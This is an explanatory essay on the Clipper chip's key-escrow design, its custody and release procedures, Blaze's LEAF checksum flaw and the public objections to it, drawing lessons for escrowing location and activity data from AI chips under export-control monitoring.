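# Key escrow and the Clipper chip: lessons for holding AI chip monitoring data in escrow

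## What key escrow is, and what data about AI chips could be held in escrow

Key escrow means keeping a copy of a decryption key with a third party, who releases it only under set conditions. The best-known attempt was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones and similar equipment that the US government proposed in April 1993. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and they would join the halves only for a lawful wiretap. Only AT&T ever built a full product around the scheme, and the government eventually abandoned it.

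Thirty years later, the Clipper chip has become part of a debate about AI chips. The Chip Security Act, one of three chip-security bills that may go into the US Senate's annual defence bill, would require a way of checking where advanced AI chips are, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Researchers have also proposed central registers of every such chip and its owner. This data is worth stealing and easy to misuse, so a government might place it, or the keys to it, with outside custodians, much as the Clipper plan did with telephone keys. *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware*, an August 2025 post by the chip designer NVIDIA, cites the Clipper chip as a warning against government backdoors in the company's processors. But a record of a chip's location is different from a backdoor, so how far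 the warning applies depends on what the custodian would hold and how often anyone would need to look at it.

### One encrypted phone call

Suppose Alice telephones Bob, and each has a small encryption device wired between the telephone and its handset. AT&T announced such a device, the TSD-3600, in 1992. It converted speech into a stream of 4,800 bits a second and encrypted the stream before it reached the line, according to Blaze (2011), who worked in AT&T's research laboratory at the time and describes the device in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*.

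The scrambling uses a secret key, a string of random bits. The same key scrambles and unscrambles, so Alice's and Bob's devices must both have it and keep it secret from everyone else. Someone who taps the line gets only the scrambled form, called ciphertext. Bob's device uses the key to recover the readable form, called plaintext, which here is Alice's voice.

That leaves the problem of getting a key to Bob's device over a line that someone may be tapping. Public-key encryption solves it. Bob's device has two matching keys, a public one that it gives to anybody who asks and a private one that never leaves it. What the public key scrambles, only the private key can unscramble. So Alice's device makes up a fresh secret key for this one call, scrambles that key with Bob's public key, and sends the result ahead of the conversation. The fresh key is the session key, and a careful device throws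 it away when the call ends. (AT&T's device used a relative of this method, Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which the two devices swap numbers and each computes the same session key from them.)

Write $m$ for the digitised speech, $K$ for the session key, and $E$ with a subscript for encryption under the key that the subscript names. An ordinary encrypted call puts two things on the line:

$$E_K(m), \qquad E_{\text{Bob}}(K).$$

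Key escrow adds a third item, $E_{\text{custodian}}(K)$, which is the session key encrypted under the custodian's public key. A wiretapper with a court order records all three, takes the third to the custodian, and gets back $K$, which decrypts the call. The strength of the cipher makes no difference, because nobody has to break it. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), a report by fifteen computer scientists and security specialists, describes this scheme as a frequent and seemingly attractive suggestion before rejecting it. The Clipper chip did the same thing, but with a secret key built into each chip instead of the custodian's public key.

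Spare keys have legitimate uses. Denning and Branstad (1996), in *A Taxonomy for Key Escrow Encryption Systems*, define an escrow system by its "backup decryption capability", which they expect ordinary users and company officers to use as well as government officials. Many firms that encrypt their staff's laptops keep copies of the keys in case an employee falls ill or forgets a password. The dispute in the 1990s was about giving the government a copy.

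The US National Research Council's *Needs for Access to Encrypted Information* (1996) supplied the terms for that debate. It used "exceptional access" for cases in which an authorised outsider obtains the plaintext. The word "exceptional" was meant to stress that such access falls outside the original transaction. When Alice calls Bob, for example, neither has agreed to let a wiretapper listen. The council also chose "exceptional" as the opposite of "routine", a distinction that matters a good deal for AI chips.

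### What there is to know about an AI chip

An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that trains or runs AI models. Large data centres hold tens of thousands of them. Export-control officials want to know when chips sold to a permitted country are moved to a forbidden one. About $1 billion of NVIDIA chips reached China this way in three months, according to a Financial Times investigation cited in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025). Some regulators also put duties on large training runs, as the EU does above $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). These regulators rely on figures that developers report about themselves (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026), and chip data would help them check those figures.

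The most basic item is the chip's identity. A serial number identifies the chip in written records, and recent chips can also prove their identity by signing messages with a key that each one carries. In Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that NVIDIA released for general use in 2026, newer chips sign measurements of their own state, and a remote service compares these with the expected values. The owner learns whether the chip is genuine and whether anyone has altered its configuration.

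An owner can declare a chip's location, or a location check can test it. In a location check, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the signed reply, which limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel roughly 200 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 km. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the precision of such methods between 10 and 1,000 km. That is often enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building.

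A chip's hardware does not record who owns it, so a chip registry relies on people to report ownership. The registry that IAPS sketches would hold each chip's serial number, the company that bought it, and the place or country where it is deployed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a system in which owners register their chips with a central regulator and update the entry at every sale, and judges it feasible in under a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would also have the registry record what owners say they are using the chips for.

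Activity data shows how heavily chips are being used and roughly what for. For customers who install it, Fleet Intelligence collects data on utilisation, power draw, temperature, memory bandwidth and hardware errors, and streams it to NVIDIA's cloud in near real time. Companies that rent out computing already have similar data in their billing records, which list the chips used, the hours of use and the amount of network traffic. Ansari reports that software classifiers using power, network and processor readings identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Those customers were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against people disguising their work.

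Even so, this data does not include the customer's training data, model or prompts, and a location check in particular exposes none of what the chip is processing. The data most resembles the telephone company's record that Alice rang Bob at nine from her office and talked for ten minutes, whereas Clipper concerned what they said. Abelson and colleagues treat such records, along with callers' location histories, separately from the content of calls; phone companies kept them for their own purposes and police got them by subpoena. A scheme that gave access to customers' own encrypted files would be a different proposal with different legal problems. *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, argues that compelling computing providers to give the government access to such files may amount to an unconstitutional search.

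### Holding a key, or holding the data

The Clipper plan's escrow agents would have held only keys, not the calls themselves. Someone who stole the keys from both agencies would still have had to tap a phone line, and could not have recovered a call that nobody had recorded. The National Research Council observed that communications are transient whereas records endure, and this transience gave telephone calls some accidental protection under key escrow.

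A readable chip registry has no such protection. It stores the data itself, so anyone who copies it gets every recorded owner and location, past and present, without having to intercept any communications. The custodian also has to worry about whether the data is true. Anyone can test an escrowed key by decrypting a sample with it, but a registry can perfectly preserve an entry that was a lie when someone entered it.

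Encryption allows different parties to hold the logs and the key needed to read them. A data centre could keep its own encrypted activity logs and deposit only the key with a custodian. This arrangement is the closest to Clipper, but it leaves the logs with the party that has the most reason to delete them, and the key is useless if they are gone. Alternatively, one custodian could store the encrypted logs while another body holds the key. The logs would then survive even if the data centre deleted its own copy, and a thief would have to steal from both bodies to read them. However, both bodies would also have to cooperate whenever someone had a good reason to read the logs.

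"Escrowed chip data" could mean any of these, and an objection that rules out one may not apply to another. For instance, the theft of a custodian's keys is disastrous if the thief can also get the ciphertext, but much less serious if not. The security case against Clipper can still apply to systems that involve no keys. Abelson and colleagues say their analysis also covers systems that give direct access to plaintext, and their example is a police demand for fast, automated access to social networks' data.

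### Opening one record, or reading all of them

The Clipper plan also assumed that calls would rarely be decrypted. According to the National Research Council, American federal and state courts authorised about 1,000 wiretap orders a year in the mid-1990s, each covering about 2,500 conversations. Judges and clerks can handle that many orders individually. Denning and Branstad accordingly describe the part of an escrow system that recovers plaintext as active only when a specific authorised recovery requires it, so the keys can stay in a safe the rest of the time.

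Some uses of chip data would fit this pattern well. For example, a customs officer might find a crate of GPUs with no plausible paperwork and ask who bought the chips with those serial numbers. The request concerns a specific case, someone can write down the reason for a judge to read, and the custodian opens only a few entries.

But much of what governments hope to learn comes before there is any case to investigate. IAPS lists uses such as spotting chips that have stopped reporting, chips whose reply time has suddenly changed (which may mean they were moved), and large clusters of chips active in one region. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) also relies on the authorities noticing when a large number of chips stop reporting. To notice a missing report, someone must be expecting it and check for it. Finding an unannounced cluster requires the locations of everyone's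 chips, including those of owners who aren't suspected of anything.

The volume of data is also much larger. Fleet Intelligence runs its integrity checks daily or on demand. A daily check on 100,000 chips produces 36.5 million readings a year, and no court will authorise each one separately. A program can read them and alert a person only when something looks wrong. Because the program must have access to the escrowed data every day, the safeguard has to be a limit on what it may pass on and to whom, rather than the difficulty of getting access.

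This kind of reading hardly counts as exceptional access under the National Research Council's definition. If reporting is a condition of sale, the buyer knows about it from the start, and the reading is within the terms of the sale. This is more open than a wiretap, but it is also closer to permanent supervision, and a buyer in another country may well mind it more.

Clipper failed in the 1990s for several reasons, which do not all apply equally to AI chips. Blaze found that users could defeat the mechanism meant to make them send the escrowed copy of the session key. Critics asked why anyone should trust the government with the keys, how it would protect them, and why a criminal would choose a telephone whose calls the police had said they could decrypt. That last objection seems weaker for AI chips, because a handful of companies design and make the best ones and a smuggler has few alternatives.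 Protecting the custodian's store looks harder than it did in 1993 if the store contains the data itself and someone has to open it every day.

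## 1993 to 1994: how the Clipper chip split its keys, and the flaw found in it

### A new cipher for AT&T's telephone

The Clipper chip began as a substitute for the encryption chip in a single product, AT&T's TSD-3600. The first version of the device used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's published cipher for unclassified data, which had 56-bit keys. Blaze judges that the device made eavesdropping on a call effectively infeasible with the technology of the time, even for police with a court order.

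*Clipper Encryption* (Sessions, 1993) set out what the government meant to do about it. The document was a secret briefing for the National Security Council by Sessions, the director of the FBI, and is now public with many passages blacked out. AT&T expected to have made 10,000 of the DES devices by April 1993. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and designs American ones, had developed a chip at the Justice Department's request. Its cipher was stronger than DES, but police with legal authority could decrypt a call as it took place. The FBI proposed that the government buy 9,000 AT&T devices containing the new chip, at about $1,000 each, and suggested taking the money from a fund of seized assets.

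AT&T agreed and recalled the DES version of the device. It announced a Clipper version on 16 April 1993, when the government announced the chip. American law let companies sell any cipher at home, so the government had to persuade AT&T. According to Blaze, it did so partly by promising a large order.

The NSA called the new cipher Skipjack. Its key had 80 bits, which allowed $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, times as many keys as DES. Blaze remembers the NSA drawing up the escrow plan in a hurry, but Skipjack itself was older. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), which turned the scheme into a voluntary federal standard, cites a secret specification of the cipher from May 1991. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department.)

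The NSA kept the Skipjack algorithm secret to protect the escrow feature. *Key Escrowing Today*, published by Denning and Smid in September 1994, explains that anyone who knew how Skipjack worked could have put it into a product that gave the police no access. Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST, and Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, was one of several outside cryptographers the government had invited to examine the cipher. The cryptographers reported no significant risk that it contained a hidden weakness. The article describes the system in detail but does not assess how well the safeguards would work. The NSA published Skipjack in June 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper.

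### What the chip put on the line

Suppose Alice and Bob both have Clipper devices. The devices agree on a session key $K$ for the call, and each passes $K$ to its own chip. Neither chip will decrypt anything until it receives a Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF, from the other chip. The LEAF is a 128-bit block containing an encrypted copy of $K$ intended for a wiretapper. Bob's chip can't extract $K$ from Alice's LEAF, but it doesn't need to, because it already has $K$.

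To make the LEAF, Alice's chip first encrypts $K$ under its unit key $U$, a permanent 80-bit secret that belongs to that chip alone. It attaches its own 32-bit chip number $N$ and a 16-bit checksum $c$, which is a short number computed from other data so that a change in the data will usually spoil the match. Then it encrypts the whole block under the family key $F$, another 80-bit key, which is the same in every chip:

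$$\text{LEAF} = E_F\big(\underbrace{E_U(K)}_{80\text{ bits}},\ \underbrace{N}_{32\text{ bits}},\ \underbrace{c}_{16\text{ bits}}\big).$$

A wiretapper first uses the family key to decrypt the outer layer, which contains the chip number. The wiretapper can then give that number to the two escrow agents, ask for their halves of the unit key $U$, and combine them. $U$ decrypts the session key $K$, and $K$ decrypts the call. Because both parties encrypt with the same session key, the unit key of either chip is enough to hear both sides.

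The family key hid the chip number from ordinary eavesdroppers but not from the police. Every police decryption machine had to contain the family key, because the police needed the chip number to request a unit key. The two escrow agents had no part in this step, so an agency with such a machine and access to a line could identify the chips at both ends of a Clipper call without requesting any key. Splitting the unit keys therefore protected only what the callers said.

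### Two halves of one key

Giving each of two agencies half of an 80-bit key is an obvious but bad way to divide it, because each agency would have only the other 40 bits to guess. That is about a trillion possibilities, compared with about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ for the whole key.

Clipper used exclusive-or instead, an operation that compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Each half is as long as the key itself, and the key is the exclusive-or of the halves, bit by bit. With 8 bits in place of 80:

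| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Half A | 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 |
| Half B | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 |
| Key (A exclusive-or B) | 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 |

A thief who steals only half A has no reason to prefer any of the 256 possible keys, because each key has exactly one half B that fits. The key would be 00000000 if half B were 01101100, for example, and 11111111 if half B were 10010011.

The same holds for half B, even though someone may have calculated it from the key. Write $U$ for the key and suppose that half A came from 8 fair coin tosses, made without regard to $U$. Then for any key $u$ and any value $b$ of the second half,

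$$P(B = b \mid U = u) = P(A = u \oplus b) = \tfrac{1}{256},$$

where $\oplus$ stands for exclusive-or. The probability is the same whatever $u$ is, so seeing $b$ teaches the thief nothing about the key. No amount of computing power changes this. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) put the point correctly for the public: knowing one component made decryption no more feasible than knowing neither.

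The argument holds only if half A is truly random and independent of the key, so it depends on how the halves are generated. If either agent loses its half, nobody can recover the key from the other half, which is why the custody procedure involved so many spare copies.

### Floppy disks and double-locked safes

On 4 February 1994, Attorney General Janet Reno named NIST and the Treasury Department's Automated Systems Division as the two escrow agents. The Justice Department said it had chosen them because they could guard sensitive information and respond quickly when a wiretap picked up encrypted communications. Harris (1994), testifying for the department that May, added that the Treasury division worked around the clock and was outside the Treasury's law-enforcement agencies. But both agents belonged to the executive branch. Denning (1993), in *The Clipper Chip*, a summary written three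 days after the first announcement, had expected that one or both might be independent of the government.

The chips came from the factory without keys. Mykotronx, the company that designed them, programmed them in a secure room of the kind the government uses for its most sensitive intelligence. At least one officer from each escrow agent had to be in the room. If one had to step out, everyone left, and it took both officers to unlock the door again. The officers watched the programming but could not do it themselves, and the technician who ran the equipment could not act for an escrow agent.

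The equipment could program about 120 chips an hour. At that rate, the chips for the government's 9,000 telephones would have taken 75 hours, but a million chips would have taken 8,333 hours, nearly a year of work day and night with the officers present. NIST planned a faster facility. Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* gives the price of a chip as $16 unprogrammed and $26 programmed, so programming in the secure room raised the price by more than half.

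Before each session, both agents generated random numbers on their own PCs and brought them on floppy disks. Some were used to make the unit keys. Others, called "key numbers", protected the halves of those keys. A workstation in the room combined one key number from each agent into an encryption key and used it to encrypt every half before writing it to disk. An agent therefore could not read even its own half without the other agent's key number. Someone who stole the disks holding the halves from both agencies could not have read them without the key numbers.

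The workstation wrote each agent's halves to four identical disks. For each agent, two officers took two disks each back to their agency in numbered packages that would show any tampering. Two disks went into a main safe and two into a backup safe. Each safe had two locks and took two people to open.

Retrieving a key from escrow took nearly as many people. When police on a lawful wiretap suspected encryption, they passed the call through a decrypt processor, a PC with a special circuit board, which displayed the chip number. The agency conducting the wiretap then sent each escrow agent a certification of its legal authority. Two officers from each agent opened a safe, copied its half of that chip's key onto a new disk, and carried it by hand to the police listening post, along with the disk that held their key number. They checked that the decrypt processor's serial number matched the request,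 loaded their disks, and typed in the date on which the wiretap's authority would expire. The processor decrypted and joined the two halves. The officers destroyed the disks holding the halves and took the key numbers back with them.

When the wiretap ended, a police officer commanded the machine to erase the unit key, and both escrow agents were supposed to receive confirmation. If none arrived in time, they were to report the case to the Justice Department. Each site logged when keys were made, stored, requested, released and deleted. The escrow agents kept their logs in the safes, where no one could alter them alone. Denning and Smid acknowledge that logs detect misuse only after the fact, but they expected the logs to be a strong deterrent.

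All this describes the interim system of mid-1994, which had a single prototype decrypt processor and had never released a key for a real case. The final system was supposed to let police start decrypting within two hours of giving both agents a valid certification. The agents would have had few requests to handle, about three a day even if every one of the thousand or so wiretap orders that American courts issued each year had involved a Clipper telephone. But four officials with floppy disks could hardly reach any police listening post in the country within two hours, so NIST planned to keep the encrypted key halves on workstations and send them electronically, under further encryption. This would have made the release faster, but it would also have moved the halves from safes to computers that outsiders might be able to reach.

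### Where the key was whole

Splitting a key protects it only while it is in two pieces. Each unit key also existed whole in the workstation that generated it, in the chip, and in any decrypt processor that received it. The chip was built to resist being taken apart, but the key's protection in the workstation and the decrypt processor depended on procedure.

Denning's 1993 summary describes the first plan for generating keys. An officer from each agency would type an 80-bit secret number, or seed, into a laptop in the secure room. The laptop would encrypt each chip's serial number under the two seeds to produce the two halves, then combine these into the unit key. It would write three disks, one for each agency and a third with the complete unit keys, for programming the chips. Everyone would then discard whatever remained in the room, and perhaps destroy the laptop. Each session would cover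 about 300 chips. Anyone who learned the two seeds, and knew Skipjack and the fixed padding, could have recalculated all 300 keys without access to the disks.

Steven Bellovin, a colleague of Blaze's at AT&T, put this worry to Denning in June 1994 and published the reply (Bellovin, *a bit more information on key escrow*, 1994). By then the officers also typed arbitrary characters at the workstation, which went into the keys along with the seeds. Denning answered that the seeds alone could not reveal the keys for a production run, because a thief would also need those characters and because the exact formula was classified. This improved on the laptop plan, but how much depends on how unpredictable the typing was, and a secret formula is a weak defence against the insiders whom the split was meant to guard against. The seeds, the typing and the formula also all came together in one machine.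 Anyone who had tampered with its software could have copied the keys there, and storing them in safes at two agencies would not have prevented that.

The government's standard required a safer procedure, with each half of the key "independently generated and stored by an escrow agent". Each agent could then have generated a random half and loaded it directly into the chip, which would have combined the two internally, so no workstation would ever have held a complete key. The standard allowed for chips that accept a key in components. In the procedure that Denning and Smid describe, however, the workstation generated the unit key and one half, then computed the other half from them.

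The protection from splitting the key ended again at the listening post, where the decrypt processor joined the halves and gave the police a working key in a machine they controlled. The escrow officers had entered an expiry date, but in the interim system the key was erased only when the operator gave the command. Automatic deletion was another feature of the final system. The decrypt processor did have some protection. It needed a physical key to start, encrypted its stored data, and offered only a few menu commands.

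The unit key was also permanent, so it could unlock every session key the chip had ever sent or would ever send. Denning and Smid note that police could use it to decrypt calls they had taped between the start of the wiretap and the key's arrival. This was reasonable because those tapes might contain evidence, but the key would have worked equally well on a tape made three years earlier or after the court order had expired. Even if a phone deleted its session key at the end of a call, a copy remained in the LEAF on any recording of that call. The court order limited by date which calls police were allowed to decrypt, but nothing in the key enforced those limits.

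The standard allowed a chip's unit key to be entered only once, so the owner could not change it afterwards. If a copy leaked, the owner would have to replace the chip, and the leaked key would still decrypt old recordings. Releasing session keys one at a time would have limited each release to one call, but would have required a new request to the escrow agents for every call. An average wiretap order covered well over a thousand conversations, which helps explain why the designers preferred to hand over the unit key.

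In his FBI briefing, Sessions had warned that compromise of the list of stored keys could allow unauthorised access, and that its loss would shut out even lawful wiretappers. He wanted the procedures to be flawless, and added that the method "must also create a strong perception that it is faultless".

### Who could ask for a key

The Attorney General's procedures for releasing keys came out on the day she named the escrow agents. Mike Godwin, a lawyer at the civil-liberties group Electronic Frontier Foundation, circulated the text that afternoon (Godwin, *doj_escrow_intercept.procedures (fwd)*, 1994). Separate versions covered federal criminal wiretaps, wiretaps by state and local police, and foreign-intelligence surveillance.

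All three procedures began with a certification. It had to name the agency and the person vouching for the request, state that the agency had legal authority for the wiretap, and give the date that authority ended. It also had to identify the source of the authority, for instance by a court docket number, and list the serial numbers of the Clipper chip and the decrypt processor. Under the procedures, each escrow agent "shall release the necessary key component" on receiving the certification. The procedures did not instruct the agents to examine the court order or require anyone to show it to them.

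The 1994 procedures were looser than the earlier descriptions. In February 1993 Sessions had told the National Security Council that the custodians would disclose their halves only when served with legal process, meaning a court order or an authorisation under the wiretap statutes. Denning wrote in a summary that April that police would take a warrant to each custodian. Under the 1994 procedures, investigators certified their own legal authority. A government attorney had to confirm the certification, but if it came from a federal investigative agency, the attorney could do so "as soon thereafter as practicable", by which time the custodians would already have handed over their halves. For state wiretaps the chief prosecutor had to submit the request in person, so a lawyer was involved from the start.

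Requiring two escrow agents gave little protection against a false request, because both relied on the same certification and had to comply if it looked correct. Dividing the keys between NIST and the Treasury protected them against a burglar or a corrupt employee at one of the two agencies, but the main safeguard against a dishonest investigator was a paper trail. In federal cases, the Justice Department had to verify afterwards that an authorisation existed and that the investigating agency could no longer decrypt. In state cases, the text provides only that the department "may" inquire.

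The procedures gave no remedy to people whose calls the police had decrypted. Each version ends by stating that it does not create "any substantive rights for individuals intercepted through electronic surveillance". If officials broke the rules, a defendant could not use the breach to have lawfully acquired wiretap evidence thrown out. An agency with a valid court order could therefore keep a unit key too long, or obtain it on a defective certification, and still use the recordings at trial. Federal wiretap law let people sue whoever tapped their line illegally, but the procedures added no right to sue a careless escrow agent. The Attorney General had issued the procedures, so a successor could rewrite them without going to Congress.

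The word "escrow" suggested stronger protection than Clipper phone owners had. In an ordinary escrow, such as the deposit on a house, both parties can see the terms and a court can enforce the agent's duties. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) noted those legal obligations and traced the use of the term in cryptography to the Clipper announcement. The owner of a Clipper phone had made no agreement with NIST or the Treasury, and had few terms to hold either agency to.

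### A 16-bit check

Most criticism of Clipper in its first year concerned either trust in the government or the secret cipher, which outsiders could not examine. Blaze asked what stopped people from protecting their messages with Skipjack without sending a working LEAF, a question that an outsider with the hardware could answer.

After a briefing at AT&T's laboratories, the NSA invited Blaze to its headquarters, gave him samples of a new device and agreed that he could publish what he found. The device, then called Tessera, was a plug-in card for personal computers. It contained Capstone, a larger chip related to Clipper that could also exchange keys and sign messages. The government intended Capstone first for secure military e-mail. Unlike the telephone, which was a sealed product, the card let a programmer send data to it directly and see how it responded.

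The receiving chip enforced the escrow. Bob's chip would not decrypt until it had accepted Alice's LEAF, so Alice could not leave the LEAF out and still talk to him. Blaze found that a chip rejected a LEAF if even one of its 128 bits had changed, and that it also rejected a genuine LEAF from an earlier session key. The checksum evidently depended on the current session key and on the starting value that the two chips used to synchronise.

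But Bob's chip could not check the part of the LEAF that mattered to the police. To confirm that the LEAF contained the session key, it would have had to decrypt $E_U(K)$ with Alice's unit key, which no other chip was allowed to hold. It also could not verify that the chip number was Alice's. It could only compute the 16-bit checksum from the values it had and compare the result with the checksum in the LEAF.

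Sixteen bits have $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible values, so someone testing random blocks would need about 65,536 trials on average to find one that passed. Denning and Smid put the time at about 42 minutes, which is 26 trials a second. Blaze calls a device that sends such a block as its LEAF "rogue." It has the full protection of Skipjack and works normally with honest users' equipment, but its LEAF is useless to a wiretapper.

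A longer checksum would have prevented this. Each additional bit doubles the expected work, so a 32-bit checksum would have multiplied it by 65,536. At the same speed, finding one LEAF would have taken 2.75 million minutes, or a little over five years, and that LEAF would have worked for only one session.

The designers had known this. A technical fact sheet from NIST, which Ferguson reposted as *NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (1994), explains how they arrived at a 16-bit checksum. Communications engineers worried that a telephone on a noisy line would fail if it had to deliver a fixed block without error, and manufacturers at first opposed having any checksum. They eventually accepted one provided the whole LEAF stayed within 128 bits. The encrypted session key took 80 bits. The chip number had started at 25 bits, but the designers lengthened it to 32 so that several manufacturers could each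 have their own range, which left 16 for the checksum. The shorter chip number would have left 23, raising the 42 minutes to about three and three-quarter days.

So the government's means of enforcing escrow had to fit in the space left after everyone else's needs were met. The design also had a deeper weakness. A communications device normally checks incoming data for its owner, who suffers if the data is wrong, but Bob loses nothing if Alice's LEAF is useless. Only the police need it to be genuine, and they aren't there when Bob's chip accepts it. They discover a bad LEAF only when they have a court order and try to open the call. Later cryptographers worked on ways to prove that a deposited key is genuine without revealing it, but Clipper had no such method.

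Blaze circulated a paper, *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, in the spring of 1994 and sent a copy to the NSA. Someone passed it to the New York Times, which put the story at the top of its front page. NIST issued its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* on 2 June. NIST stressed, correctly, that the finding did not help anyone read another person's calls. The flaw damaged only the government's access. NIST also said that the researchers behind the scheme had "recognized and accepted" that users could nullify that access if they took enough time and trouble.

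The official defence was good for telephones. A 42-minute delay is too long for connecting a call, and Blaze conceded in his draft that even the 28 minutes he estimated there was too long. Denning and Smid added that the AT&T device gave users no way to test LEAFs and ended the attempt if a valid one did not arrive promptly. The standard created another obstacle by requiring one session key for both directions of a call. If Alice sent a useless LEAF but Bob did not cheat, his chip would still send a valid one containing the same key, and the police could ask for Bob's unit key instead.

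E-mail lacks both protections, because the sender can prepare a message overnight and no LEAF comes back from the other end. NIST's fact sheet defends 16 bits as adequate "for the first intended application", which was the telephone, but Capstone carried the same field into a card for e-mail and stored data. For those uses, officials relied on a repair in which production cards would count faulty LEAFs and pause or lock if there were too many. This could work well. If a card locked after ten failures, a sender trying random blocks would have only about 1 chance in 6,554 of getting one through first. But the limit could not be too strict, because noise can damage a genuine LEAF, and a card that locked after one or two bad ones would have locked out honest users with a poor connection.

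NIST also argued that anyone who wanted to escape a wiretap would find it simpler to buy a device without escrow, or to encrypt the call with a second device before Clipper encrypted it again. That was surely true in 1994, but it also supported the critics who asked why a criminal would choose a Clipper telephone.

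## 1993 to 1996: why the public, industry and foreign buyers refused it

On 29 July 1993, months before Blaze tested the Tessera card, NIST (1993) issued a press release that called the proposed standard voluntary and invited written comments until 28 September. Replies came from 22 federal bodies, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals. Nearly all the industry organisations and individuals opposed the standard, according to NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), the notice that announced its adoption on 9 February.

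Many of these people had not written independently. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had collected 225 of the 298 comments from industry and individuals as e-mails and forwarded them to NIST. More than 80% of the 298 repeated points EFF had made.

| Objection | Industry organisations (of 22) | Individuals (of 276) | Also made by EFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government had not announced details of the escrow system | 19 | 213 | Yes |
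| Secret algorithm | 15 | 193 | Yes |
| Threat to individual rights, including lack of an independent escrow agent | 10 | 199 | Yes |
| Too early, with encryption policy still undecided | 8 | 181 | Yes |
| Harm to American companies' sales abroad | 8 | 28 | No |
| No guarantee against a later ban on other encryption | 5 | 200 | Yes |
| Criminals unlikely to use it | 1 | 20 | No |

In the table, at least 181 individuals raised each objection that EFF had also made, and no more than 28 raised either of the other two. The industry numbers vary more, which suggests that companies picked the points that mattered to them. Their most common complaint was that the government had told them too little.

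### The objections and NIST's answers

When NIST asked for comments, nobody outside the government knew who the escrow agents would be or how police would get a key from them. Seven federal bodies and the 19 industry organisations complained about this, and a member of NIST's own advisory board called the notice "content-free". NIST replied that the standard covered only the technology, that the Attorney General was responsible for the agents, and that the law did not require public comment on them. The Attorney General named the agents on 4 February 1994, more than four months after the comment period closed.

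NIST was right about who was responsible for what, but a buyer depends on the procedures as much as on the chip. The five outside experts who reviewed Skipjack for the government had already written that the security of a call depended on the whole system, including how the escrow agents protected their halves of the keys (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993, *SKIPJACK Review*).

Some commenters said that the government could not be an independent escrow agent. NIST did not address independence in its answer, which was that the chip would protect federal calls equally well whoever held the keys, and that the Justice Department had assured it that the system respected privacy rights. The National Academies explained in 1996 that everyone in the executive branch ultimately answers to the president, so corruption at the top could reach both escrow agencies at once. The Treasury, which held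 half of every key, could also conduct wiretaps in some circumstances. Courts would have been more independent, but judges would then have had to rule on any misuse within their own branch. The National Academies thought the best argument for government custody was that voters can replace a government that behaves badly. That helps only if voters find out, and police would have obtained keys without telling the people whose calls they were decrypting.

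NIST said that the secret algorithm, Skipjack, had no trapdoors or known weaknesses, and that escrow depended on keeping it secret. The outside review was better evidence of the cipher's strength. Skipjack's key was 24 bits longer than DES's, so the work of trying every key doubled 24 times. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, Skipjack would take $24 \times 1.5 = 36$ years to become as cheap to break this way as DES was in 1993. Brickell and colleagues also looked for shortcuts and found none. But they had only about a month, so they mostly reviewed the NSA's own evaluation, and NSA staff helped them run their tests.

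The reviewers assumed that an attacker already knew how Skipjack worked, and concluded that its strength did not depend on secrecy. The secrecy therefore did nothing to protect users. It protected police access and the NSA's design methods, and it prevented buyers from checking what was in the chip. The usual check is to compare a chip's output with that of an independent implementation, which no buyer had. Denning told the National Academies that the reviewers had made this comparison, but buyers still had to trust that later chips were the same as those tested.

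NIST noted that the administration had said it would not propose laws to limit encryption. In a July 1993 set of answers that EFF reprinted, the administration reasoned that regulating private encryption would be imprudent because its measures "may be sufficient" to make escrowed encryption the easiest kind to get. That reasoning would be much weaker if the measures failed. The National Academies added that no administration can bind the next, and that widespread voluntary use of escrowed encryption would put in place the infrastructure for a ban on unescrowed encryption. Even so, lawyers at the Congressional Research Service concluded in October 1994 that requiring Clipper outside federal computer systems would take legislation.

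NIST answered the objection that criminals would avoid escrowed devices by saying that the administration wanted the devices to spread widely, so that strong encryption would be available and affordable. This answer has some merit. Many criminals use whatever is at hand, as the National Academies observed, and some would forget that police could decrypt their calls, or talk more freely because the telephone seemed secure. Officials accepted that careful criminals would buy something else. But escrow would help police catch the careless ones only if Clipper telephones sold well enough to become the usual secure telephone.

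A few comments did change the standard. One person asked for a rule that the parts of a key be independent, and NIST added it. Another suggestion led to the use of a single session key for both directions of a call. But when an industry organisation warned that one disclosed unit key could be used to decrypt everything its chip had ever encrypted, NIST replied that controls on the use of that key were outside the standard, and that future chips might include such controls.

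### What the government could fairly claim

The chip gave police no new right to listen, because they still needed legal authority for every wiretap. Most telephone calls at the time were unencrypted, so anyone with a pair of alligator clips could listen in from the basement of an apartment house. A Clipper telephone would have kept that eavesdropper from understanding the call. The government also approved Clipper devices for its own information up to the SECRET level, which suggests it trusted the cipher.

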